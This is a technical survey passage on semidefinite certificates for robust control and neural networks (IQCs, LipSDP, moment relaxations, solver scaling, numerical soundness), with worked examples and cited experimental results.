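# Scalability and conservatism of semidefinite certificates for large learned systems

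## What a semidefinite certificate proves, and where it loses accuracy

A semidefinite certificate is a set of matrices and numbers, found by a numerical optimizer, from which anyone can check that a system obeys a stated bound. The bound may concern stability (disturbances die out), gain (how strongly the system can amplify a signal) or sensitivity (how far the output can move when the input moves a little). The method comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that deals with machines whose models are partly wrong. *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1997) gave it the general form that control engineers still use. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a program that applies the method to neural networks.

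Two things limit the method. The computation it requires grows steeply with the size of the system, and the bound it proves is usually above the true worst case, a gap called conservatism. A conservative bound is still true, but it is less useful. For example, suppose an image classifier's top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, and a certificate shows that this lead changes by at most $L$ times the size of any change to the input. Then no input change smaller than $m/L$ can change the classification. If the certified $L$ is ten times larger than it needs to be, this guaranteed radius is a tenth of what it could be.

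### Semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix $P$ is positive semidefinite, written $P \succeq 0$, when $z^\top P z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. This is equivalent to $P having no negative eigenvalue, and to $z^\top P z$ being a sum of squares. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ gives $(z_1 - z_2)^2$. A finite computation on $P$ can therefore check the inequality for infinitely many vectors.

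A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is a condition of the form $F_0 + x_1F_1 + \dots + x_mF_m \succeq 0$, with known symmetric matrices $F_i$ and unknown numbers $x_i$. Although the matrix is linear in the unknowns, the region it describes can be curved. For example, the matrix with rows $(x,1)$ and $(1,y)$ is positive semidefinite when $x$ and $y$ are nonnegative and $xy \ge 1$, a region bounded by a hyperbola. Minimizing a linear function of the unknowns under such a constraint is a semidefinite program (SDP). Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996) point out in *Semidefinite Programming* that the constraint is nonlinear and nonsmooth but convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993) showed in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* that many problems in control theory are of this kind.

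### A known plant and its uncertain parts

Robust control starts by splitting a system into two parts. The first is the plant $G$, a known dynamical system that is usually linear. The second, $\Delta$, contains everything that is difficult to analyze, such as delays, saturating valves, and parameters known only to within a range. The plant sends a signal $v$ to $\Delta$, which returns a signal $w = \Delta(v)$.

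Nobody needs a full model of $\Delta$ to analyse the loop. It is enough to know some quadratic inequalities that $v$ and $w$ always satisfy. If $\Delta$ never amplifies, for example, the energy of $w$ is at most the energy of $v$. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality of this sort on whole signals. Write $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ for the components of the two signals at frequency $\omega$, and let a star mark the conjugate transpose. The constraint then reads

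$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Big( \hat v^{*}\Pi_{11}\hat v + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\,(\hat v^{*}\Pi_{12}\hat w) + \hat w^{*}\Pi_{22}\hat w \Big)\, d\omega \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The multiplier $\Pi$ is the matrix with diagonal blocks $\Pi_{11}$ and $\Pi_{22}$ and off-diagonal blocks $\Pi_{12}$ and $\Pi_{12}^{*}$. It determines the inequality and may vary with frequency.

*Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems* (2024) sets out the stability theorem in three conditions. Scale the uncertain part by any factor between 0 and 1, counting the sign of the feedback as part of $\Delta$: the loop's equations must remain solvable, and the scaled part must still satisfy the IQC. The plant, for its part, must satisfy the opposite inequality strictly at every frequency:

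$$G^{*}\Pi_{11}G + G^{*}\Pi_{12} + \Pi_{12}^{*}G + \Pi_{22} \;\preceq\; -\epsilon I \quad \text{for some } \epsilon > 0 .$$

Roughly, a signal that sustained itself around the loop would have to make the same quadratic expression both nonnegative and negative. With the no-amplification constraint, $\Pi$ is diagonal with entries $1$ and $-1$, and the plant's condition becomes $G^*G \preceq (1-\epsilon)I$, so the loop is stable if the plant always shrinks the signals passing through it. A loop can fail this condition and still be stable, because the theorem covers every $\Delta$ that satisfies the constraint, including many that are very different from the real one.

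### Multipliers and the S-procedure

An uncertain part usually satisfies several constraints at once, and the analysis should use them together. The standard device is the S-procedure. Suppose the quadratic expressions $q_1(z), \dots, q_m(z)$ are all nonnegative for any $z$ the system can produce, and the goal is to prove that $q_0(z) \ge 0$ as well. Look for weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$q_0(z) - \lambda_1 q_1(z) - \dots - \lambda_m q_m(z) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } z .$$

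If such weights exist, $q_0$ is at least a sum of nonnegative terms, which completes the proof. The left side is a quadratic expression whose matrix depends linearly on the weights, so finding them means solving an LMI. Like $\Pi$, the weights are multipliers that determine which of the available constraints are used and how they are combined.

Failure to find weights does not show that $q_0$ can be negative. Pfifer and Seiler (2015), in *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems*, show geometrically what gets lost. Their uncertain part is the difference between a delayed signal and the original. At each frequency it multiplies the signal by a complex number that lies on a circle of radius 1 centred at $-1$ and inside a certain disc centred at 0. The number therefore lies in the lens where that disc overlaps the disc bounded by the circle.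 Any weighted sum of the two constraints describes another disc, which covers the lens and some area outside it. For two constraints of this type, the covering discs taken together still determine the overlap, but for three or more they might not.

### The same argument for a neural network

A feed-forward network alternates multiplication by weight matrices with activation functions that act on each neuron separately. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. The simplest bound multiplies the largest singular value of each weight matrix and the largest slope of each activation function. This product is easy to compute but can be very loose. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier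 experiments in which it was too large by factors from about a hundred to more than $10^{20}$.

LipSDP treats the weight matrices as the known plant and the activations as the uncertain part. The common activations ReLU (which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise), tanh and the sigmoid all have slopes between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by $p$, its output changes by some $q$ between 0 and $p$, and

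$$q\,(p - q) \ge 0 .$$

This is a quadratic constraint on increments, the differences between two runs of the network. Increments are suitable because the Lipschitz constant is defined over pairs of inputs. Taking differences also cancels the biases, the constants that each layer adds before its activations, because $(Wx+b) - (Wy+b) = W(x-y)$.

Give every neuron its own nonnegative multiplier and apply the S-procedure to the inequality $\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le \gamma\|x-y\|^2$. For a network with $l$ hidden layers and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_{l+1}$, the result is the LipSDP condition, here in the layout of Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*:

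$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ -\Lambda_1W_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & \ddots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & \ddots & \ddots & -W_l^\top\Lambda_l & 0 \\ \vdots & \ddots & -\Lambda_lW_l & 2\Lambda_l & -W_{l+1}^\top \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & -W_{l+1} & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Each $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix holding the multipliers of layer $k$. The matrix in the condition is block-tridiagonal because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. If the condition holds, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and minimizing $\gamma$ gives the best bound of this form. This bound is never worse than the product bound, since Syed and Hu give multipliers, equal within each layer, that satisfy the condition when $\gamma$ is the square of the product bound.

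The multipliers have to be diagonal for the certificate to be valid. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a seemingly tighter version with extra multipliers coupling pairs of neurons, but Pauli and colleagues later found that it can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant, so that number is not a guaranteed upper bound.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has one input, two hidden neurons and no biases. It equals $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first weight matrix is the column $(2,1)$, with singular value $\sqrt5$, and the second is the row $(1,-1)$, with singular value $\sqrt2$. The product bound is therefore $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

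For LipSDP, let the input change by $\delta$, and let the two neurons' outputs change by $a$ and $b$. The slope constraints are $a(2\delta - a) \ge 0$ and $b(\delta - b) \ge 0$, and the output changes by $a - b$. To prove a bound of 2 one must show that $4\delta^2 - (a-b)^2$ is nonnegative. Take multipliers 1 and 2, each with the factor 2 that the matrix form carries, and subtract:

$$4\delta^2 - (a-b)^2 - 2a(2\delta - a) - 4b(\delta - b) = \begin{bmatrix} \delta \\ a \\ b \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \delta \\ a \\ b \end{bmatrix} .$$

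The right side equals $(2\delta - a - b)^2 + 2b^2$, a sum of squares, so the matrix is positive semidefinite and the bound of 2 is proved. The two multipliers and the number 4 are the whole certificate. (In the block-tridiagonal layout, which divides everything by $\gamma = 4$, the same multipliers appear as $1/4$ and $1/2$.)

Better multipliers cannot bring the bound below 2, because the LipSDP condition does not contain the biases. Shifting the second neuron's threshold gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which has the same weights as the original function and differs only in a bias. Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron is active, so this new function has slope 2 there, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Any certificate must hold for both functions, so the bound for the original cannot fall below 2, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1.

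### The moment relaxation

A second family of semidefinite programs (SDPs) searches for the worst case directly. This search is hard because it involves products of unknowns. If a vector $y$ holds the unknowns and a matrix $X = yy^\top$ holds their products, any quadratic function of $y$ is linear in $X$. A matrix of the form $yy^\top$ is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The moment relaxation, also known as Shor's relaxation, is the SDP that requires $X$ to be positive semidefinite but drops the rank constraint. It maximizes over a larger set than the original problem does, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one.

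In the small network, suppose that each neuron's slope can be 0 or 1 independently, and write it as $(1+s_i)/2$ with $s_i = \pm1$. The network's slope is then $\tfrac12(2s_1 - s_2 + 1)$. With $y = (s_1, s_2, 1)$ and $c = (2,-1,1)$, its square is $\tfrac14 c^\top X c$, where $X = yy^\top$ is positive semidefinite with ones on its diagonal. No entry of such a matrix can exceed 1 in size, so $c^\top X c$ is at most $(2+1+1)^2 = 16$ and the slope is at most 2. The maximum occurs at $y = (1,-1,1)$, where the first neuron is on and the second is off, as in the shifted network between 0 and 1.

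Both routes give 2 because they solve dual problems. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, proved that LipSDP is the dual of this relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Duality pairs a maximization with a minimization, and every feasible value of the minimization is an upper bound on the maximum. Here the multipliers are the dual variables, one for each constraint, and the two optimal values are equal.

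Any multipliers that satisfy the LMI prove a valid bound, even if the solver stopped well short of the optimum, whereas a moment matrix gives an upper bound only if it is optimal. However, a moment solution can show that the bound is exact. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), which bounds a ReLU network's sensitivity around one chosen input, proves that this is the case if the optimal matrix has rank one. For deeper networks, the slope is a product over layers and no longer quadratic. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, restore the quadratic form by adding a variable for each product of neurons in different layers, which makes the program much larger.

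### Three sources of conservatism

The small network separates the ways in which a certificate can lose accuracy. All the bounds below are short hand calculations.

| What the proof uses | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Each layer on its own (product bound) | 3.16 |
| Slopes in [−1, 1], one multiplier per neuron | 3 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], one multiplier shared by both neurons | 2.08 |
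| Slopes in [0, 1], one multiplier per neuron | 2 |
| The function itself | 1 |

A certificate can lose accuracy when it describes a component such as ReLU incompletely. A proof that uses only the fact that ReLU's slope lies between −1 and 1 cannot give a bound below 3. Adding the fact that ReLU never decreases lowers the bound to 2. Kuang and colleagues make the same comparison for general weights. Lowering the bound from 2 to 1 would require information about biases, and Kuang and colleagues construct networks on which omitting it loosens the bound by far more than a factor of two. Omitting biases does not always loosen the bound for trained networks, though. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured input changes by their largest coordinate. Trying every on–off pattern of the neurons gave a worst case of 175.24,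 and sampling the slope at 200,000 actual inputs reached the same figure, so accounting for biases would not have lowered it. The SDP's bound of 185.18 was about 6 percent too high for a different reason.

That 6 percent comes from the S-procedure, which can only add the constraints with constant weights, called multipliers. In the hand example, forcing both neurons to share one multiplier raises the bound from 2 to 2.08. Giving each neuron its own multiplier removes the loss there, but not in general. For one hidden layer, one output and Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times the worst case over independent slopes. They doubt that this factor can easily be improved, because guaranteeing a smaller one is NP-hard for the underlying general matrix problem. Their guarantee does not extend to deeper networks. Richer multipliers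 can tighten a bound where the constraints behind them are valid, but they give the solver more unknowns.

**Splitting the system into pieces** also loses accuracy. The product bound analyses each layer alone and multiplies the worst cases. In the example, the first layer sends every input along the direction $(2,1)$, while the second amplifies most along $(1,-1)$, so no input meets both worst cases. The product bound misses this and gives 3.16, although a bound of 3 is possible even with the crude slope description. The loss compounds with depth. On an eight-layer network from the same MNIST experiments, the product bound was about 82 million, the SDP over the whole network gave 8,327, and the largest slope found by sampling was 1,131. Part of the product bound's excess comes from its cruder description of the activations. The sampled figure is only a lower limit on the true value, so the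 SDP bound may be too high by up to a factor of about seven.

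## What an interior-point solver costs, and when it fails

Analysing a whole system in one semidefinite program avoids the loss from splitting it, but the solver must work with one large matrix. The standard accurate solvers are interior-point methods. They need few iterations, and nearly all of their computation goes into forming and solving a linear system at each one.

### One iteration

*Fast Algorithms for SDPs derived from the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma* (Balakrishnan, 2003) gives the usual primal-dual formulation. The primal problem is to minimize $c^\top x$ while keeping $S = F_0 + x_1F_1 + \dots + x_mF_m$ positive semidefinite. The dual problem has an unknown matrix $Z \succeq 0$ that must satisfy $\mathrm{tr}(F_iZ) = c_i$ for every $i$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For any feasible $x$ and $Z$, the two objective values differ by $\mathrm{tr}(SZ)$. This gap is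 never negative, so at every iteration it bounds how far the current objective value is from the optimum. Under mild conditions, the gap is zero at the optimum.

Each iteration starts with $S$ and $Z$ positive definite, meaning that all their eigenvalues are above zero. If the gap is small enough, the solver stops. Otherwise it looks for changes $\Delta x$, $\Delta S$ and $\Delta Z$ that respect the linear constraints and bring the product $SZ$ closer to zero. That last condition is nonlinear, and Newton's method replaces it with a linear one. Eliminating $\Delta S$ and $\Delta Z$ leaves $m$ equations for the $m$ entries of $\Delta x$:

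$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{tr}\big(F_i W^{-1} F_j W^{-1}\big)\,\Delta x_j = r_i , \qquad i = 1,\dots,m .$$

Here $W$ is a positive definite matrix that changes at each iteration, and the $r_i$ are known numbers. The solver then reconstructs $\Delta S$ and $\Delta Z$ and, if necessary, shortens the step so that $S$ and $Z$ stay positive definite. The iterates therefore stay strictly inside the cone of positive semidefinite matrices, which gives the method its name, and approach the boundary only in the limit.

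In these equations, the matrices are $n \times n$, and $m$ is the number of unknowns in an LMI or the number of constraints in a moment relaxation, where the unknown is the matrix itself. Computing $W^{-1}F_jW^{-1}$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for each $j$, or $n^3m$ in all. Combining the results with every $F_i$ takes $n^2$ operations for each of $m^2$ pairs, and factorizing the system takes $m^3$. Each iteration therefore takes $O(n^3m + n^2m^2 + m^3)$ time and $O(n^2 + m^2)$ memory. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) give these figures in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*. They add that on a regular computer most general-purpose solvers cannot handle $n$ above a few hundred together with $m$ above a few thousand.

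### A plant with 1,000 states

The stability theorem for IQCs requires an inequality on the plant to hold at every frequency, which amounts to infinitely many matrix conditions. The Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov (KYP) lemma turns them into one. Let the plant be $\dot x = Ax + Bw$ with $n$ states, and let $M$ be the matrix of the quadratic expression that must be nonnegative, with the multipliers entering it linearly. If the input $w$ can steer the state anywhere, the inequality holds at every frequency exactly when some symmetric matrix $P$ satisfies

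$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB \\ B^\top P & 0 \end{bmatrix} + M \;\succeq\; 0 .$$

The term containing $P$ is zero at every frequency. For a sinusoidal signal, $Ax + Bw = j\omega x$, so the term equals the real part of $2j\omega\, x^*Px$, which is zero because $x^*Px$ is real. Control engineers call $P$ a Lyapunov matrix because $x^\top Px$ acts as stored energy in stability proofs.

$P$ is only an auxiliary variable, but it has $n(n+1)/2$ unknown entries, while there may be only a few dozen multipliers. With 1,000 states, $P$ alone has 500,500 unknowns, so the linear system for each iteration has about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ coefficients. Storing them in double precision takes 2 terabytes, or half that if the solver stores only one triangle of the symmetric matrix. Factorizing the matrix takes roughly $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or close to 12 hours at a trillion operations per second,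 and the solver must repeat this at every iteration because the coefficients change. In general, the number of unknowns $m$ grows like $n^2$ and the factorization time grows like $m^3$, or $n^6$, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by 64.

### Solvers built for this structure

Balakrishnan, reporting joint work with Vandenberghe, Hansson and Wallin, shows that most of this computation is avoidable. Take a plant with a single input. The dual step $\Delta Z$ then consists of an $n \times n$ block $\Delta Z_{11}$, a column $\Delta\tilde z$ of $n$ numbers, and one corner entry. The dual constraint associated with $P$ is

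$$A\,\Delta Z_{11} + \Delta Z_{11}A^\top + \Delta\tilde z\,B^\top + B\,\Delta\tilde z^\top = 0 ,$$

and this fixes the whole block once the column is known. $\Delta Z$ therefore has $n+1$ free numbers where a general solver works with about $n^2/2$ unknowns for $P$. A further substitution removes $\Delta P$, which leaves $n + p + 1$ equations for a problem with $p$ multipliers. With 1,000 states and 50 multipliers there are 1,051 equations, whose coefficients occupy about 9 megabytes.

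Solving the reduced system takes $O(n^3)$ operations and building it takes $O(n^4)$. A refinement that uses the eigenvalues of $A$ reduces the building step to $O(n^3)$ as well. On a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, with 100 states and 100 multipliers, the general-purpose solver SeDuMi took 324.7 seconds per iteration. The $O(n^4)$ method took 3.3 seconds per iteration after 21.7 seconds of preparation, and both solvers needed a similar number of iterations, between 7 and 15. With 50 multipliers, the refined version handled 500 states at 119 seconds per iteration. At 1,000 states on the same machine, an iteration would take about 16 minutes if that time grew cubically, and about ten years if SeDuMi's time grew with the sixth power of the number of states.

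These methods solve the same SDP, so they add no conservatism, but they depend on the plant having few inputs. With $k$ inputs, the column becomes an $n \times k$ block, and the reduced system has about $nk$ unknowns. In robust control, the plant's inputs include the signals coming back from the uncertain parts, so a system with as many uncertain channels as states again has order $n^2$ unknowns, and the methods lose their advantage.

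Several groups developed solvers along these lines. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1995) had already treated $L$ simultaneous Lyapunov inequalities of size $m$, using $O(m^{5.5}L^{1.5})$ operations in the worst case and typically closer to $O(m^4L^{1.5})$. *On the implementation of primal-dual interior-point methods for semidefinite programming problems* (Vandenberghe, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) reports savings of several orders of magnitude from the KYP structure, and Wallin and Hansson built a dedicated solver, *KYPD*, for the same class of problems. *Fast algorithms for solving IQC feasibility and optimization problems* (Kao and Megretski, 2001) tested two other kinds of algorithm and found them much faster than the conventional method, though only on one numerical example. Kao and Megretski continued this work with Jönsson in *Specialized fast algorithms for IQC feasibility and optimization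 problems* (2004).

Some methods avoid $P$ altogether. Parrilo's doctoral thesis gives an outer-approximation method for frequency-dependent LMIs, meant for plants with many states. Such a method imposes the inequality at a few frequencies, solves the resulting much smaller problem, searches for a frequency at which the answer violates the inequality, adds that frequency and repeats. Wallin, Kao and Hansson use a related idea in *A cutting plane method for solving KYP-SDPs*, adding constraints called cutting planes one at a time to exclude wrong answers. The intermediate answers from these outer methods prove nothing, because they still violate the inequality somewhere.

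### The count for a neural network

A feed-forward network has no state that evolves over time, so LipSDP needs no Lyapunov matrix. The LipSDP matrix has one row for each input, hidden neuron and output, and the unknowns are $\gamma$ and one multiplier per hidden neuron. When hidden neurons far outnumber inputs and outputs, $n$ and $m$ are both close to the number of hidden neurons, $N$, and the general formula gives time of order $N^4$ and memory of order $N^2$. Doubling $N$ therefore makes the solver take about 16 times as long. These estimates ignore the zeros in the block-tridiagonal matrix, which a solver can exploit.

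Moment relaxations are reputed to scale worse, taking $O(n^6)$ time and $O(n^4)$ memory. Those figures apply when $m$ is of order $n^2$, either because the relaxation has a constraint for every pair of neurons or because the solver treats every matrix entry as a separate unknown. The basic relaxation needs less of both. In the version used in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), each hidden neuron adds four constraints: its output is at least zero, is at least its input, equals either zero or its input, and lies between a lower and an upper bound computed beforehand. For 10,000 neurons, these constraints give a linear system of about 13 gigabytes, while a system with one equation per matrix entry would need 20 petabytes.

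### Deep networks and the missing interior

Ueda and colleagues found that a solver can fail on relaxations of deep networks even when the matrices are small, which they attribute to the loss of strict feasibility. An SDP is strictly feasible if some positive definite matrix satisfies all its linear constraints, which gives the feasible set an interior for the iterates to move through. If the primal and the dual are both strictly feasible, both have bounded optimal solutions and the gap between their optimal values is zero. Without strict feasibility, the gap may be positive or there may be no finite optimal multipliers, and the solver's stopping test can fail.

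A two-by-two matrix shows how small errors grow in this situation. Suppose the constraints force the top left entry to be 0 and the bottom right entry to be 1. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros along that row, so the off-diagonal entry must also be 0. If the solver lets the top left entry be $10^{-8}$ instead, the off-diagonal entry can be as large as $10^{-4}$.

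To measure the interior of the feasible set, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest $\lambda$ for which some feasible matrix has all its eigenvalues at or above $\lambda$. This number is positive exactly when the problem is strictly feasible. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. They used 512-bit arithmetic, which carries about 150 decimal digits, compared with 16 for double precision. For each depth and dataset, they had 50 problems, one for each combination of five networks and ten images.

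Up to 8 layers, the solver finished on 94 to 100 percent of the problems. At 10 layers it finished on 18 percent for MNIST and 26 percent for Fashion-MNIST, at 12 layers on 2 and 4 percent, and at 16 layers on none. The matrix for a 10-layer network has at most 226 rows, so size did not cause the failures. On MNIST the average $\lambda$ fell from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at 2 layers to $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$ at 8, and at 10 layers it was slightly negative, at $-4 \times 10^{-10}$. The true value cannot be negative, because any run of the network supplies a feasible matrix. By 10 layers the solver's error was therefore larger than the quantity it was computing, so the experiment does not show whether the interior is empty or just very thin, either of which would give an ordinary solver trouble.

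To explain this effect of depth, Ueda and colleagues point to inactive neurons, which output zero for every permitted input. If the program contains an upper bound of zero for such a neuron, the corresponding diagonal entry must be zero, so no feasible matrix is positive definite. But their preprocessing removes every neuron whose computed upper bound is zero, and the argument does not apply to inactive neurons with loose, positive bounds. They also prove that a neuron with very small weights limits how large the smallest eigenvalue can be. This could explain the value measured at 8 layers only if some neuron's weights and bias together had length below about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, and rescaling the weights to eliminate such neurons hardly helped.

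The bounds on hidden neurons are a more direct mechanism. If a neuron's output must lie between $l$ and $u$, a short calculation shows that the smallest eigenvalue of any feasible matrix is at most $(u-l)^2/4$. For a neuron that barely switches on, with a range from 0 to $10^{-4}$, this limit is $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, and a deeper network has more neurons that could have such a narrow range. These bounds are only part of the explanation, because $\lambda$ still fell from about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ at 2 layers to $9 \times 10^{-10}$ at 10 when Ueda and colleagues kept only the bounds on the input.

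They tried five remedies:

- **ε-SDP** lets the equation that defines ReLU be off by up to 0.01.
- **LeakySDP** allows outputs slightly below zero when a neuron's input is negative.
- **D-Scale** rescales the rows and columns of the matrix by the neurons' upper bounds.
- **W-Scale** rescales each layer's weights so that no neuron's are very small, and compensates in the last layer.
- **B-Remove** drops the bounds on all hidden neurons.

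They tested these on full-size MNIST images in double precision, alongside the original relaxation (SDP-IP) and LayerSDP, a later variant that uses the layer structure and adds further linear constraints. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the gap fell below $10^{-6}$.

| Layers | SDP-IP | LayerSDP | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale | B-Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
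| 8 | 98 | 82 | 100 | 82 | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

B-Remove is the simplest of the five and did best. Over all seven depths tested, it failed on 17 of 350 problems, while SDP-IP failed on 144. Ueda and colleagues report that B-Remove weakens the bounds only a little, while ε-SDP weakens them noticeably. They could compare the bounds only on problems that every method solved, almost all of which involve networks of 8 layers or fewer. The weakening at 12 or 16 layers, where B-Remove is most needed, remains unmeasured. Even when a problem is solved, the optimal bound may be too weak to prove that the network is robust.

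Ueda and colleagues found the same problem on four networks that other researchers had used as benchmarks, with 2 to 9 layers of 100 neurons. The smallest eigenvalues were again at or near zero, regardless of the training method.

LipSDP's own condition keeps its interior at any depth. One can make the block matrix positive definite by choosing small multipliers for the first layer, smaller ones for each later layer, and then a large enough $\gamma$. Its entries then differ by factors that can grow with every layer, so a solver may still run into rounding trouble.

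### From a numerical answer to a proof

A solver returns floating-point numbers that satisfy the constraints only approximately. When Ueda and colleagues tried the commercial solver MOSEK, it violated equality constraints by on the order of $10^{-6}$, and its settings also permit slightly negative eigenvalues.

Optimal certificates are especially vulnerable to such errors because the optimum lies on the boundary of the cone. For the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the matrix that proves a Lipschitz bound of 2 has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If a solver returned 3.9999999 where the corner entry should be 4, the quadratic expression would equal $-10^{-7}$ at $\delta = 1$, $a = 2$, $b = 0$, so the matrix would not be positive semidefinite and would not prove a bound. One can repair the certificate by keeping only the multipliers, setting any negative ones to zero, rebuilding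 the matrix from them and raising $\gamma$ slightly. With 4.0004 in the corner, the same multipliers give a positive definite matrix, which proves a bound of 2.0001. The final test of positive definiteness must also be reliable. It can use exact fractions, or floating-point arithmetic with a proven limit on the accumulated rounding error.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows how much those two options can differ in running time. His certifier uses spectral norms (largest singular values), as the product bound does, and solves no SDP. The common way to compute a spectral norm approaches it from below, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix $A$ by $A^\top A$. Each replacement squares the norm, so taking repeated square roots of an easy upper bound on the last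 matrix's norm gives a tight upper bound on the first's. For a network trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, the computation took tens of hours with exact fractions and 19.5 seconds in double precision with tracked rounding errors. The results agreed to within a few parts in $10^{11}$.

A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic may still be false for the network as it runs, because the network's own computations are rounded too. Murray tested an existing certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. On ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only for perturbations between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. He then altered the MNIST network by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a compensating bias to the output. In exact arithmetic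 these biases cancel almost completely, and the certifier's Lipschitz bounds ignore biases, so it still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. With the same alteration, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

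No larger Lipschitz constant repairs this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore subtracts a separate allowance. If $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the running network computes and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the perturbation, his test is

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0 .$$

$E_{\text{ctr}}$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the given input, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every other input within $\varepsilon$ of it. Both come from a recursion that carries the error forward layer by layer, together with a check that no number overflows. The theory has been checked in the Rocq proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it has not been formally verified.

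This test lowers the certified share of MNIST images from 95.74 to 95.50 percent and that of CIFAR-10 images from 46.12 to 18.90 percent. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95 percent. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the inputs, which are very large relative to the perturbation. A network of the same architecture trained on handwritten characters loses only 1.16 percentage points. The test certifies no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

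Murray's theorem accepts any valid Lipschitz constant, so a checked SDP bound could replace his. The rounding allowance would not shrink, because the recursion that computes it multiplies spectral norms across layers, as the product bound does. His networks were trained to keep those norms small. On an ordinary deep network, where the product bound can be thousands of times the SDP bound, the rounding allowance could use up the margin gained from the tighter bound.

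## Frequency-dependent multipliers and the growth of the analysis problem

The computation required for a control analysis depends on the number of states. Frequency-dependent multipliers add states to those of the plant, which makes the problem larger. But they can also make the bound much tighter, because they incorporate what engineers know about how an uncertain component behaves over time.

### What a constant multiplier assumes

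Suppose the uncertain part is a gain $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that $w = \delta v$. Then $v^2 - w^2 \ge 0$ at every moment, whether $\delta$ is fixed or changes over time. A constant multiplier weights this difference equally at all frequencies, so a proof that uses such a multiplier covers gains that change at any speed.

A fixed gain satisfies more constraints than a varying one because it multiplies each frequency component separately. The inequality $|\hat v|^2 - |\hat w|^2 \ge 0$ therefore holds at every frequency, and the weight can be any nonnegative function $x(\omega)$. The same holds for an unknown dynamical system that never amplifies, provided it does not change over time. A varying gain can violate the inequality at some frequencies because it moves energy between them. For example, $\cos\omega_1t$ times $\cos\omega_0t$ has components at $\omega_0 \pm \omega_1$, where the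 input had none. *Finite Horizon Robust Synthesis Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Buch and Seiler, 2020) therefore uses a dynamic filter in the constraint for time-invariant uncertainties and a static one for a time-varying parameter.

The difference can be large. Connect two uncertain gains in a ring with two known filters, where $s = j\omega$:

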